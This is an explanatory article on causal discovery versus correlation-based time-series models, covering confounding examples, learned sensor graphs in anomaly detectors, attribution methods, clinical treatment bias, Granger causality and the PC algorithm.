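# Can causal structure learning make time-series models more interpretable and trustworthy than correlation-based ones?

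## What separates a causal model of a time series from a correlational one?

A multivariate time series records several quantities repeatedly over time, such as a factory's sensor readings or a patient's vital signs. Engineers and clinicians fit statistical models to these records to forecast the next values, detect failing machines, or estimate which patients will get worse. Most of these models are correlation-based, meaning that the fitting procedure keeps any statistical relation that lowers the prediction error, whatever produces it. Causal discovery, also called causal structure learning, is the attempt to infer from the same records which variables affect which others. Hasan, Hossain and Gani (2023), in *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data*, recommend building causal knowledge into opaque AI systems to make them easier to explain and more reliable.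 Advocates also expect a causal model to keep working when it is used in a new plant or hospital.

*Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, a data set from a water-treatment testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is a typical industrial record. It contains the values of 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves) over 11 days of continuous operation. The plant ran normally for seven days, and researchers attacked it 41 times during the other four.

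*Salzburg Intensive Care database (SICdb)* describes an Austrian collection of intensive care records in which machines log vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation every second. Laboratory results are far less regular because a physician has to request each test, and does so in response to the patient's condition. Whether a result exists therefore depends partly on how ill the patient seemed.

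Effects take time in both settings. A pump that speeds up now raises a flow reading downstream some seconds later, and a drug may need minutes to move blood pressure. This delay, counted in time steps, is called the lag. Most series also resemble their own recent past, which statisticians call autocorrelation. For example, a tank that is nearly full now was nearly full a second ago.

### A pump and two pipes

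Suppose that one pump feeds two separate pipes. At every step the pump setting X takes a new random value with mean 0 and variance 1, where 0 stands for the usual setting. Sensor Y on one pipe responds a step later, and sensor Z on the other pipe responds two steps later:

Y(t) = 0.8 × X(t−1) + noise

Z(t) = 0.8 × X(t−2) + noise

The two noise terms are independent of each other and of the pump, and each has variance 0.36. Each sensor has a variance of 0.8² + 0.36 = 1. Y at one step and Z at the next both depend on the same pump setting, so their covariance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Because both variances equal 1, their correlation is also 0.64.

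An operator can use this correlation to forecast Z even though neither pipe affects the other. If Y reads 2 now, the best forecast from Y alone is that Z will read 1.28 at the next step. Such forecasts account for about 41% of the variance in Z.

Suppose the operator opens a valve on the first pipe and forces Y to 2. The forecast for Z is still 1.28, because the input is 2 whether the pump or the operator produced it. But the expected value of Z is 0, the same as if the operator had left the valve alone. To change Z, the operator has to act on the pump. Setting X to 2 raises the expected value of Z to 1.6 two steps later. The correlation is useful for predicting Z while the plant runs as usual, but not for predicting what happens when someone changes Y.

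The pump setting, X, is a confounder here, meaning a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither acts on the other. If the record includes X, the problem is easy to spot because Y adds no information about Z once X is known. Some discovery methods test for this property, called conditional independence. If the record omits X, more data on Y and Z will not help. In a different plant, Y could vary at random with variance 1 and the first pipe could empty into the second, so that Z(t) = 0.64 × Y(t−1) + noise with variance 0.59. If all the random quantities are normally distributed, the records of Y and Z from the two plants have exactly the same statistical properties, but forcing Y would change Z only in the plant where the pipes are connected.

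The example is simpler than a real plant in one respect, because real pump settings persist. If each setting were 0.9 times the previous one plus new random noise, with the variance still at 1, Y would correlate 0.42 with Z five steps later and 0.52 with Z one step earlier. Two causal links would then produce correlations at many lags, both forward and backward in time.

### Interventions, equations and graphs

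*One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on causal discovery for time series, defines an intervention as a change to the process that generates the data, such as treating a sick patient or holding a variable at a chosen value. Under the most common definition of a cause, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, one variable causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. The intervention need only be possible in principle. Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a value from setting it. The distribution of Z when Y is observed to be 2 is p(Z | Y = 2), and its distribution when someone sets Y to 2 is p(Z | do(Y = 2)). In the pump example, the two means are 1.28 and 0, respectively.

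A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The two equations above, together with the rule that X is random, form one. To predict the effect of an intervention, the analyst replaces the equation of the forced variable and keeps the others. Forcing Y to 2 replaces its equation with Y(t) = 2, and Z is unaffected because Y does not appear in its equation. The regression formula "Z is about 0.64 times the previous Y" describes the original data accurately, but applying it to this intervention would wrongly give a next Z of about 1.28.

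A causal graph is the diagram of such a model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An intervention on a variable deletes the arrows that point into it, because its usual causes no longer control it. Causal graphs for time series take several forms, which Assaad, Devijver and Gaussier define formally in *Survey and Evaluation of Causal Discovery Methods for Time Series*. A full graph has a separate node for every variable at every moment of the record. Analysts can rarely infer it, since they usually have only one observation of each variable at each moment. If the causal relations stay the same throughout, a short stretch of the full graph, called the window graph, is enough. The window graph keeps the lags, so for the pump it has arrows from X(t−1) to Y(t) and from X(t−2) to Z(t). A summary graph drops the lags and has one node per series, so it shows only that X acts on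 Y and on Z.

A summary graph omits the lags, so an operator who has only that graph knows that the pump moves Z but not how long to wait. A summary graph can also contain loops, which a window graph cannot, because no effect comes before its cause. In an example from Butler and colleagues, an intravenous drug acts on a patient's state one step later. If a nurse also adjusted the drug according to the patient's state, the summary graph would have arrows running both ways between drug and patient, and it would not show which change came first. Even so, Assaad and colleagues find the summary graph sufficient for many purposes and easier for an expert to check, since experts often know that one variable affects another without knowing the exact delay.

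Arrows in published graphs can have meanings other than Pearl's. Butler and colleagues list two: an arrow can mean that one series helps to predict another, which is the idea behind Granger causality, or that two series move in a coupled, synchronised way. The different meanings often lead to the same graph, but not in the pump example when X is missing from the record. There, an arrow from Y to Z is right if it means that Y helps to predict Z, but wrong if it means that intervening on Y changes Z.

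### Forecasting models and questions about actions

This distinction now matters in practice because people use forecasting models to predict the effects of actions. Time-series foundation models are large networks, pretrained on many series, that forecast a new series without further training. Several accept planned future values of an input, such as a dosing plan or a pump schedule, and users compare the forecasts under different plans.

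In *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, Bai (2026) tested four such models on simulated series similar to the pump example, with a lagged common cause affecting both a control variable and an outcome. In one experiment, the control had no effect on the outcome, but the models' forecasts changed by 0.44 to 0.72 units for each unit of change in the control. Ordinary regression gives 0.42 when it leaves out the common cause. On series where the control varied at random, the same models correctly showed no effect.

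To check whether the models' errors came only from missing information, Bai built pairs of systems with matching statistics but different true effects, like the two plants above. Without the common cause in the data, regression could not distinguish the members of a pair. When Bai supplied the common cause, including its future values, regression recovered the whole difference between the two effects, while the forecasting model Chronos-2 recovered 75% of it and TiRex-2 recovered 34%, so the models used only part of the available information. Further training on 3,000 simulated series with randomised controls reduced the error due to confounding by up to 83%, so the fault seems to lie more in the training data than in the kind of network. The models had a different problem on real equipment, a wind tunnel with randomly varying fans. Their forecasts moved by only 0.2 to 0.5 times the true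 effect, however strong the confounding was. Being this unresponsive to the control also makes them a bad basis for choosing a fan setting, but it is not the pump problem.

Shops supply a case with real commercial stakes. Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, consider a retailer who discounts more deeply when demand is about to be strong. Let β be the true effect of log price on log sales, let ξ be the demand that the data do not record, and let δ be the strength with which the retailer cuts prices in response to it. A model fitted to the sales records then learns the slope

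β − δ × Var(ξ) / Var(log price),

which exaggerates how far sales would fall after a price rise. It still forecasts well, because low prices really did coincide with high sales. In simulated markets of this kind, additional data generally improved the forecasts but did not improve the predicted effect of a price change. Without the confounding, additional data generally improved both.

Hong and colleagues compared six methods on real sales records of snack crackers. Chronos-2 had the lowest forecast error, but it predicted a fall in sales after a 10% price rise in only 83% of cases. An econometric method that relies on price changes unrelated to demand was less accurate at forecasting but predicted a fall every time. This evidence is weaker than the simulations for two reasons. Nobody knows what sales would have been at the other price, so only the direction of the prediction can be checked.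 Also, the kind of confounding described by the formula above would exaggerate the fall, so it cannot explain a predicted rise. The real records still show that forecast accuracy is a poor test of how a model responds to price.

Knowing which variables cause which is not always enough to predict the effect of an action. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) contains 37,665 forecasting tasks built from simulators of water networks, power grids, road traffic and data centres, in which the inputs drive the target. Skill is measured as the improvement over a forecast that repeats the last value. The models' skill was 48 to 85% when a future event repeated input values from the history, but fell to between −7 and 50% when the event pushed the inputs beyond their historical range. An operator who plans to run a pump faster than ever before needs to know both that the pump drives the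 flow and how the flow behaves at those speeds.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

The case for causal structure as a route to interpretable and trustworthy models contains four claims:

1. The graph describes what the model computes.
2. The graph is true of the system.
3. The model transfers to new domains, where a domain is one source of data, such as a hospital or a plant, with its own statistical distribution.
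4. People rely on the model when they should, and not otherwise.

A graph can describe a model correctly and still be wrong about the system. Many forecasting networks learn a graph, in the form of a table of link strengths between variables, by fitting it to reduce prediction error. If such a network were trained on Y and Z alone, it could learn a strong link from Y to Z that accurately described its computation but was false of the pipes. A graph can also be right about the system without describing the model, as when an engineer copies a correct graph from the piping plans and shows it beside a network whose forecasts don't use it.

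Explanation fidelity is the degree to which a graph or explanation matches what the model computes, and researchers can measure it without examining the system that generated the data. *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (Tunyi, 2026) approximates a trained forecaster with a simpler model and measures how the simpler model's predictions change when one past input takes a different value. Tunyi calls this an interventional effect, but says it is a property of the simpler model and not of the process that generated the data. In tests on simulated systems, the method found every true link in four of the five systems and 71% of the links in the largest. However, the forecaster in those tests consisted of the system's own equations, so a correct explanation of the model had to be a correct explanation of the system, which is not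 guaranteed for an ordinary trained network.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that better models and better explanations will not close this gap. Checking predictions compares the model's outputs with the system's, and checking an explanation compares it with the model, so neither tests how the system works inside. Oh and Jin accept that a model need not resemble the system if prediction is the only goal, and that an explanation can suggest hypotheses worth testing. To confirm a hypothesis about mechanism, they want evidence from elsewhere, such as established theory, similar systems of known structure, or interventions on the system itself.

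Researchers usually test whether a discovered graph is correct by comparing it with a ground-truth graph, which they know from physics, the design of the plant or having written the simulation. These comparisons and studies of prediction often use two scores. The AUROC is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen real case (a true link, a real fault or a patient who deteriorates) above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, against recall, the share of real cases that are flagged. It suits rare events because guessing scores only the share of real cases in the data.

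Neither score measures transfer unless the test data come from a domain not used in training. Advocates expect causal models to do well on such data because they hold that causal relations stay stable when correlations shift. But a causal graph that is correct for one plant can be wrong for another with different piping, and a correlation-based model may transfer well between two plants that run the same way.

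Scores computed from sensor data cannot measure whether operators rely on a model appropriately, acting on its correct outputs and overriding its wrong ones. A true causal graph might not change those decisions, and a false but tidy one might make an operator more confident in a bad forecast. Measuring reliance requires experiments that record what people decide both when the model is right and when it is wrong.

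## Why are the relations that forecasting models learn hard to interpret?

Many networks that forecast sensor readings also learn a graph, or table of link strengths. Drawn as a diagram, it looks much like a causal graph, and developers often offer it as an explanation. *StackVAE-G* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2022), for example, presents the graph from its anomaly detector as an aid in diagnosing failures. Whether such a graph is a sound explanation depends on how the network learns its links and whether a second training run would produce the same ones.

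### How a network learns links between sensors

A graph neural network forecasts each sensor from its own recent readings and those of its neighbours, the sensors that a graph connects to it. If nobody supplies the graph, the network has to learn it. Deng and Hooi (2021), in *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, describe a well-known example, the Graph Deviation Network (GDN), which detects faults and attacks by comparing forecasts with readings. It works as follows:

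1. Each sensor receives a vector, a list of 64 or 128 numbers that start out random.
2. For every pair of sensors, the network computes the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. Each sensor keeps the K sensors with the most similar vectors as its neighbours. Deng and Hooi set K to 15 or 30, depending on the size of the plant.
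4. The network forecasts the next reading of every sensor from the last five readings. Training then adjusts the vectors, along with all the other weights, to reduce the squared forecast error.

Nothing in this procedure compares the links with the plant's pipes or wiring. A link survives if it helps the forecast.

Three other networks choose links differently. MTGNN also keeps the top K, but it gives each sensor two vectors and computes a score that can be positive in only one direction, so it never links a pair both ways. GTS (Graph for Time Series) computes one vector from each sensor's whole training record and turns every pair of vectors into a link probability. It then samples links with those probabilities, using a smooth approximation so that training can adjust the probabilities. NRI (Neural Relational Inference) also samples links, but it infers a new graph for every short window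 of data.

The resulting tables contain much less information than a causal graph. A link strength between 0 and 1 has no sign or lag, so it doesn't show whether a rise in one variable goes with a rise or a fall in the other, or how much later. Even the direction of a link can be an artifact of the method. Cosine similarity is the same both ways, so GDN creates a one-way link only when one sensor is among the other's K closest matches but not the reverse. This depends on how many similar sensors each has, not on which changes first.

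The graph may also leave out part of the network's own computation. In GDN, as Deng and Hooi describe it, the last layers combine the results for all sensors before producing any forecast. One sensor can therefore affect another's forecast without a link between them in the graph. This limits the graph's explanation fidelity, regardless of how well it describes the plant.

### The attacked flow sensor in WADI

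Deng and Hooi's best argument for reading the links is an attack on WADI, a water-distribution testbed that extends the SWaT plant and has 127 variables in their version. The attacker fed false readings to a flow sensor, but the readings stayed within the sensor's normal range, so an alarm based only on that sensor's limits would not have gone off.

GDN scores each sensor by its forecast error, scaled by the usual errors for that sensor. During the attack, the status signal of a valve had the highest score. GDN also computes attention weights, which determine how much each neighbour contributes to a forecast. These weights were large for a few closely related sensors, including the attacked flow sensor. The valve controls the flow that this sensor measures, and the two signals normally rise together. When the false flow reading rose, GDN forecast a rise in the valve signal, but the signal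 did not rise. An operator who looked at the forecast, the valve reading and the neighbours could see that the valve signal was no longer rising with the flow reading.

This helps, since it reduces 127 variables to a handful to investigate. But the useful link runs from the flow to the valve, because GDN used the flow to forecast the valve. In the plant, the valve acts on the flow, so anyone who read the link as a causal arrow would mistake the effect for the cause.

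It is also only one case, and GDN detected it. Across WADI, GDN flagged only 40% of the time steps under attack, although 97.5% of its alarms were correct. When Deng and Hooi replaced the learned graph with one that connects every sensor to every other, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.57 to 0.51 on WADI and from 0.81 to 0.78 on SWaT. The learned graph therefore improved detection somewhat, but this comparison doesn't test whether its individual links are right.

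### Training the same network five times

If the learned links reflect the plant, separate training runs on the same data should find roughly the same ones. In *A Study of Joint Graph Inference and Forecasting*, Zügner, Aubet and colleagues (2021) trained GDN, MTGNN, GTS and NRI five times each and correlated the link scores from different runs. A correlation of 1 would mean the runs rank the sensor pairs the same way, and 0 would mean their rankings are unrelated.

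They also correlated the scores with a reference graph where they had one. For METR-LA, a record of 207 traffic detectors on Los Angeles highways, the reference came from the road distances they computed between detectors. For artificial data, it was a known graph of 100 series, in which each series is a noisy mixture of the series that point to it.

| Network | METR-LA: between runs | METR-LA: with road network | SWaT: between runs | WADI: between runs | Artificial data: between runs | Artificial data: with true graph |
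|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| MTGNN | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GTS | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| NRI | 0.44 | −0.24 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

MTGNN's links had nothing in common from one run to the next. Zügner and colleagues suspect that its way of choosing the top K passes almost no training signal back to the vectors. If so, the links would stay close to their random starting point, and a plot of them would show mostly noise.

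GDN did better on the traffic data, but its agreement on WADI was only 0.13. Deng and Hooi used WADI in the flow-sensor case, where they interpreted the links of a trained network. A second run might well have produced different neighbours for the valve.

The weak match with the road network does not by itself show that the learned graphs are wrong, because road distance only approximates the true relations between detectors. Two distant roads can fill up together because their drivers start work at the same hour. The artificial data provide a clearer test, because the reference graph generated the series. Agreement between runs was 0.64 for NRI and 0.46 for GTS, yet neither network's scores correlated with the true links. Agreement between runs is therefore a necessary check on a learned graph but a poor test of whether it is correct, since a network can repeatedly learn the same wrong links.

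Shang, Chen and Bi (2021), who developed GTS, write in *Discrete Graph Structure Learning for Forecasting Multiple Time Series* that the purpose of the graph is to improve forecasts "rather than identifying causal relationship of the series". They see no standard for judging a learned graph except forecast accuracy.

Forecast accuracy is a weak test of a learned graph, because very different graphs can forecast almost equally well. GTS's developers trained it on readings from 42 measuring units in the US power grid, with a penalty for departing from a graph chosen in advance. The real grid's layout was unavailable, so they used a simple graph of nearest neighbours. Raising the penalty twentyfold cut the mismatch with that graph from 1.93 to 0.34, while the error of 15-minute forecasts grew by only 16%. The same penalty can pull GTS towards a graph that engineers already trust. With the road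 network as the target, its link scores on the METR-LA traffic data correlated 0.52 with that network, but most of this structure came from the map rather than the traffic data.

The four networks date from 2018 to 2021, and later designs may behave differently. *DARTs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows graphs from a newer detector that look alike for training data and normal test data from SWaT, and that change visibly during an anomaly. The comparison is by eye and covers different stretches of data, not separate training runs. A network can produce steady graphs while in use but different ones after retraining.

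### Forecasting with a random graph

Zügner and colleagues also switched off the graph learning and supplied graphs of their own. On METR-LA, one hour ahead, the effects on forecast error were:

| Network | Road network | Random graph | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTS | +3.3% | +4.1% | +22.2% |
| MTGNN | −9.9% | 0.0% | +0.6% |

GTS needed a graph with few links, but which links it had hardly mattered. MTGNN forecast no better with its learned graph than with a random one, although using the road network as the graph would have reduced its error by a tenth.

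The results on SWaT were more mixed. A random graph raised the error of GTS by 24%, so its learned links contained some useful information. But a random graph lowered the error of GDN by 17% and NRI by 38%, so the links these two networks had learned were worse for forecasting than random ones.

Cini, Zambon and Alippi (2023) found much the same with a different forecaster in *Sparse Graph Learning from Spatiotemporal Time Series*. Their random graph included each possible link with a probability of 10%. One hour ahead, its error on METR-LA was 3.52, compared with 3.56 for the road network. On PEMS-BAY, a similar dataset from the San Francisco Bay Area, the errors were 1.90 and 1.99. The road network did better than the random graph 15 minutes ahead on METR-LA. The graph their method learned had lower one-hour errors than both, 3.41 on METR-LA and 1.87 on PEMS-BAY, so learning links can improve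 a forecast even when the road network does no better than random links.

*Graph-Free Learning in Graph-Structured Data* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) suggests why a random graph can help a network forecast, based on tests of four other traffic models. Replacing the tables of links between sensors with random numbers, or with the same number for every pair, barely changed the forecast errors. When the researchers blocked all exchange between sensors, three of the four models got worse. The fourth had a normalisation step that still mixed data across sensors. These results suggest that the models benefit from information about overall traffic across the network but make little use of which sensor it comes from.

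The relations are hard to interpret partly because different inputs can carry the same information. In the example of the pump with two pipes, suppose a second flow sensor, W, sits next to Y and always shows the same value. An operator without the pump record can forecast Z as 0.64 × Y, as 0.64 × W, or as 0.32 × Y + 0.32 × W. The three formulas have exactly the same error on any record, so which one a model learns depends on its random starting values, however much data it has. As a graph, the first formula has a link from Y, the second has a link from W, and the third has two weaker links. Exact copies are rare, but neighbouring traffic detectors and paired gauges on a tank give nearly identical readings.

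A sensor's own past can also predict it well without links to other sensors. On WADI, Zügner and colleagues found that a simple network that forecast each sensor from its own history alone did about as well as MTGNN (errors of 6.35 and 6.25). When a variable mostly predicts itself, wrong links add little to the forecast error, so training may not correct them.

Training on forecast error can find the right links under favourable conditions. Cini and colleagues simulated 30 series that influenced one another through 98 links, and their method recovered the graph from 30,000 time steps. Its forecasts were still as accurate as possible when it also had to learn the strength of the influences. However, their forecaster had the same mathematical form as the simulator, and the data included every series that mattered. Neither condition is guaranteed in a real plant, which is also a problem for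 newer methods that try to extract causal links from a trained forecaster.

### Attention weights and attributions

Attention weights and feature attributions explain a forecast without a learned graph. Attention weights set how heavily each input counts in a sum that the network computes to make its forecast. Because the weights are part of the computation, the survey *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) counts attention-based models as inherently interpretable.

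A feature attribution is a score that an analyst computes for each input of a finished model. Zhao and colleagues describe several, of which the simplest is the gradient: the change in the forecast per unit of change in the input. "Gradient × input" multiplies this by the input's value. Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline, often zero, and computes

(input − baseline) × average gradient on the straight path between them.

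In the pump example, if the forecast for Z is 0.64 × Y and Y reads 2, the gradient is 0.64 and the other two scores are both 1.28. All three correctly describe the forecaster, which uses only Y. But even a perfect attribution only reflects the correlation that the model has learned, and an operator who forces Y to 2 will still see no change in Z.

In practice, attributions can fail to describe even the model accurately. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built artificial series in which they knew which variables carried a signal, and when. Across recurrent, convolutional and attention-based networks, the usual attribution methods did not reliably identify those variables at those times, mainly because they did not separate the importance of a time step from the importance of a variable. Scoring the time steps first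 and then the variables improved the results substantially, so the problem lay partly in the methods and can be reduced.

Attention weights are also hard to interpret. In GDN, the weights of a sensor and its neighbours always add up to 1, so each weight is only a share of the total. A neighbour can have a large share of a sum that has little effect on the later layers. Removing attention from GDN lowered its F1 score on SWaT from 0.81 to 0.68, more than any other change that Deng and Hooi made. This shows that attention helps the detector, but not that a sensor with a large weight matters in the plant.

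The random-graph experiment by Cini and colleagues is also relevant to attention weights, because their forecaster used attention between sensors and the graph only decided which pairs could attend to each other. On PEMS-BAY, the version restricted to a random tenth of the pairs had a slightly lower one-hour error than the version with all pairs, 1.90 against 1.93. On METR-LA, its error was 3% higher. The versions also differed in one other component, so small gaps can't be attributed to the graph alone. Still, if a network can lose nine tenths of its possible connections at random and forecast about as well, a large weight on one sensor is weak evidence that the sensor is important.

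### Treatment decisions in clinical records

Clinical records pose a difficulty that pump and traffic data don't, because clinicians monitor the variables that the model uses and act on them. For example, doctors give vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, to patients whose pressure is dangerously low. Suppose the drug raises pressure by 15 mmHg, and doctors give it to patients whose pressure would otherwise be 55 but not to patients at 80. In the records, treated patients then have a pressure of 70 and untreated patients have a pressure of 80. A model fitted to these data learns to associate the drug with a pressure 10 mmHg lower, even though the drug raises pressure by 15 mmHg.

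The model's forecasts can still be excellent. As long as doctors keep prescribing by the same rule, a patient on a vasopressor is likely to have low blood pressure and to be in more danger than most. The doctor prescribes in response to the patient's condition, much as the retailer cuts prices when demand is about to change.

Comparing equally ill patients would remove the error, but only if the record allows that comparison. Doctors respond to signs that may never enter the database, such as the colour of a patient's skin. If every patient at 55 receives the drug, the database has no untreated patient at 55 for comparison, however many admissions it holds.

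Dose and pressure also affect each other, like the drug and the patient's state in the nurse example, but here the two effects have opposite signs. Falling pressure leads to a higher dose, which then raises the pressure. A learned graph would show only a strong link between the two, and a doctor can't tell from that link whether the drug works.

In a well-known case from the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had relied on the rule to send them home, they would have lost the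 intensive care that lowered their risk.

The most accurate models in that project were neural networks, but the researchers judged them too risky to use. They had seen the asthma rule in a readable model and had to assume that the networks had learned it too, perhaps along with other patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using a model that adds up a separate contribution from each variable and from some pairs of variables. The asthma effect appeared again, but this time doctors could see it and remove it.

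The case is a good argument for interpretable models and is often used as one, but the model only displayed the correlation. Nothing in the model distinguished asthma's contribution from the genuine ones. People recognised the correlation as an effect of treatment because they knew how hospitals handle asthma. The pneumonia data also had only one row of facts per patient. A forecasting model that uses dozens of vital signs and drug doses over many hours gives a doctor far more relations to check, and fewer of them will look as odd as asthma protecting patients.

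### Finding a fault without causal arrows

Defenders of learned graphs can reply that an operator often needs only to know where to look. For that, a graph must describe how the variables normally move together, so that a broken relation stands out, but it need not be causal. For the flow sensor in WADI, for example, the link ran the wrong way but still led to the right part of the plant.

Zhang, Khuri and colleagues (2026) develop this idea further in *GSLAD*. Their detector infers a graph for each window of 128 readings and groups the graphs from normal operation into a few typical patterns. It then measures how far each new graph lies from the nearest pattern, giving more weight to deviations in links that hardly vary in normal operation. Without this measurement, the AUROC on SWaT fell from 0.86 to 0.74, and the AUPRC from 0.76 to 0.21.

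To diagnose a sticking cooling-water valve in the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant, Zhang and colleagues ranked the variables by how much their links had changed. The top three were the flow of cooling water to the reactor, the reactor temperature and the temperature of the water at the outlet, all of which belong to the faulty subsystem. The third variable's score was more than 6.4 times the fourth's, which would have given an engineer a clear cutoff.

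This is better evidence than a diagram that looks plausible, because the fault's location in the simulation is known. But it covers only one fault, and a favourable one, since the sticking valve was among the three faults whose graphs differed most clearly from the rest when Zhang and colleagues compared 17 fault types. The ranking also averages the changes in a variable's incoming and outgoing links, so it identifies a disturbed group but can't separate the variable that started the trouble from those that reacted to it. Zhang and colleagues leave stronger causal interpretability to future work, and anomaly detectors built on causal graphs aim to make this distinction.

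How much the difference matters depends on what the model's user does next. In WADI, a technician could easily inspect both the valve and the flow sensor, so a short list of suspect components was enough. A doctor who sees a strong link between a vasopressor and low blood pressure has to decide whether to raise or lower the dose, and needs to know the direction and sign of the effect to do so.

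## How do prediction tests and conditional independence tests find causal links?

Causal discovery methods try to find the direction and delay of each link, which a learned graph leaves out. The two oldest families do this with statistical tests. Prediction tests, which the economist Clive Granger introduced in 1969, check whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another. Conditional independence methods start with every possible link and remove those that other variables can explain.

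### Granger causality

One series Granger-causes another if its past improves the prediction of the other beyond what the other recorded pasts already give. The standard test, which Butler and colleagues describe, uses autoregression: regression of a series on its own past values. A vector autoregression has one equation for each series, and every equation contains the past of all the series. For two sensors Y and Z, the equation for Z is

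Z(t) = a₁Z(t−1) + … + a_Q Z(t−Q) + b₁Y(t−1) + … + b_Q Y(t−Q) + noise,

where Q is the longest lag that the analyst allows. This is the full model. The restricted model leaves out the Y terms. The analyst fits both models and compares their errors with the F-statistic:

F = [(RSS_restricted − RSS_full) / m] / [RSS_full / (n − k)]

RSS is the sum of the squared errors, m is the number of coefficients that the restricted model leaves out, n is the number of time steps, and k is the number of coefficients in the full model. If Y's past adds nothing, F is about 1 on average. The p-value is the probability of getting an F at least as large as the observed one if Y's past adds nothing. If the p-value is small, the analyst concludes that Y Granger-causes Z. With more than two series, both models also include the past of all the other series.

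Granger defined a cause as something that comes before its effect and contains information about the effect that is available nowhere else. Strictly checking the second condition would require all the information in the universe, with and without the candidate cause, but a real test uses only the recorded series. Granger later described the relation as "temporally related" and remarked in his Nobel lecture that many ridiculous papers had followed from the idea.

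### Granger tests on the pump example

In the example of one pump feeding two pipes, sensor Y responds to the pump setting X after one step and sensor Z after two. Suppose the record has 500 steps but omits X. Z's own past does not help predict Z, because each pump setting is random, so the restricted model, which uses only Z's past, has an error variance of 1. Adding Y(t−1) reduces it to 0.59. With one lag of each series, F is about 345, compared with a 5% threshold of 3.9. The reverse test finds no link, because Z's past contains no information about the next pump setting. Together, the tests wrongly indicate a one-way causal link from Y to Z, when the pump drives both.

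If the record includes X and the analyst allows two lags, the arrow from Y to Z disappears. The past of X and Z reduces the error variance for Z to 0.36, which is all noise. Adding the past of Y doesn't lower it further, so F for Y is now about 1. Leaving out X instead raises the error variance to 0.59 and gives an F of about 160, so the test correctly keeps the link from X to Z.

Recording X is not enough if the analyst allows only one lag. Z depends on X(t−2), but the model includes X only at t−1, so Y(t−1) is again the best available proxy for X(t−2). The false arrow from Y to Z therefore returns, as strong as it was when X was left out.

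When pump settings persist and the record omits X, each sensor can help to predict the other. If each setting is 0.9 times the previous one plus new noise, Y's past lowers the error variance for Z by about 18%, from 0.60 to 0.49. Z's past lowers the error variance for Y by about 2%, because Z gives a second noisy reading of an earlier pump setting. A long enough record would therefore produce arrows in both directions between two pipes that don't affect each other.

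### Removing links by conditional independence

To test whether two variables are independent given some others, analysts usually compute a partial correlation if the relations are linear. They regress both variables on these others, the conditioning variables, and correlate what is left over. With a single conditioning variable, the result follows from the three ordinary correlations:

ρ(Y, Z | X) = (r_YZ − r_YX × r_ZX) / √[(1 − r_YX²)(1 − r_ZX²)]

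In the pump example, the correlation between the sensor readings Y(t−1) and Z(t) is 0.64, and each correlates 0.8 with the pump setting X(t−2). The partial correlation of Y(t−1) and Z(t) given X(t−2) is (0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / 0.36 = 0, so the pump setting accounts for the whole correlation between the sensors. Y(t−1) does not fully account for the correlation between X(t−2) and Z(t), because their partial correlation given Y(t−1) is 0.62.

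The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses such tests to search for a graph:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent without conditions.
3. Remove the link between any two that are independent given one of their neighbours, then given two neighbours, and so on.
4. Give the remaining links a direction where the data allow it.

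The search assumes that the data include every common cause. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data reflects a missing link rather than effects that happen to cancel out.

The fourth step is hard when the data have no time order. If Y and Z are independent given X, the pump X could drive both sensors, but Y could also drive X, which then drives Z. In a time series, X(t−2) comes before both Y(t−1) and Z(t), so both arrows must start at X. Time order gives every lagged link a direction, but it doesn't show that the link exists. The Granger test without X also respected time order, yet it found a false link from Y to Z.

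Autocorrelation can make the PC algorithm delete true causal links and keep false ones. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, 2020) shows this with a simulated system in which each series closely resembles its own last value and one series acts on another after one step. When the algorithm tests this link, it conditions on the driver's value two steps back. That value is nearly the same as the value one step back, so little of the driver's influence is left to detect, and the algorithm wrongly deletes the true link. Because it then stops conditioning on the value one step back, it keeps a false link from the value two steps back.

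### Too many conditions and too few data

A Granger test avoids that search by conditioning on the whole recorded past, but this makes it less sensitive. Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, measured the loss of sensitivity on a climate link whose direction is known from physics. Sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific affect air temperatures over British Columbia, but not the other way round. In 468 months of data, the two series correlated in both directions. A Granger test of each lag found only the correct direction, with a partial correlation of 0.1 at a lag of two months.

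The researchers then added artificial series to the analysis. The first depended on the Pacific temperatures but had no effect on Canada. With it included, the test found the true link in only 53% of 500 random versions. Adding six more irrelevant series reduced the figure to 40%. Each added series requires estimating more coefficients from the same 468 months, and a series that resembles the true cause also takes over part of that cause's apparent contribution.

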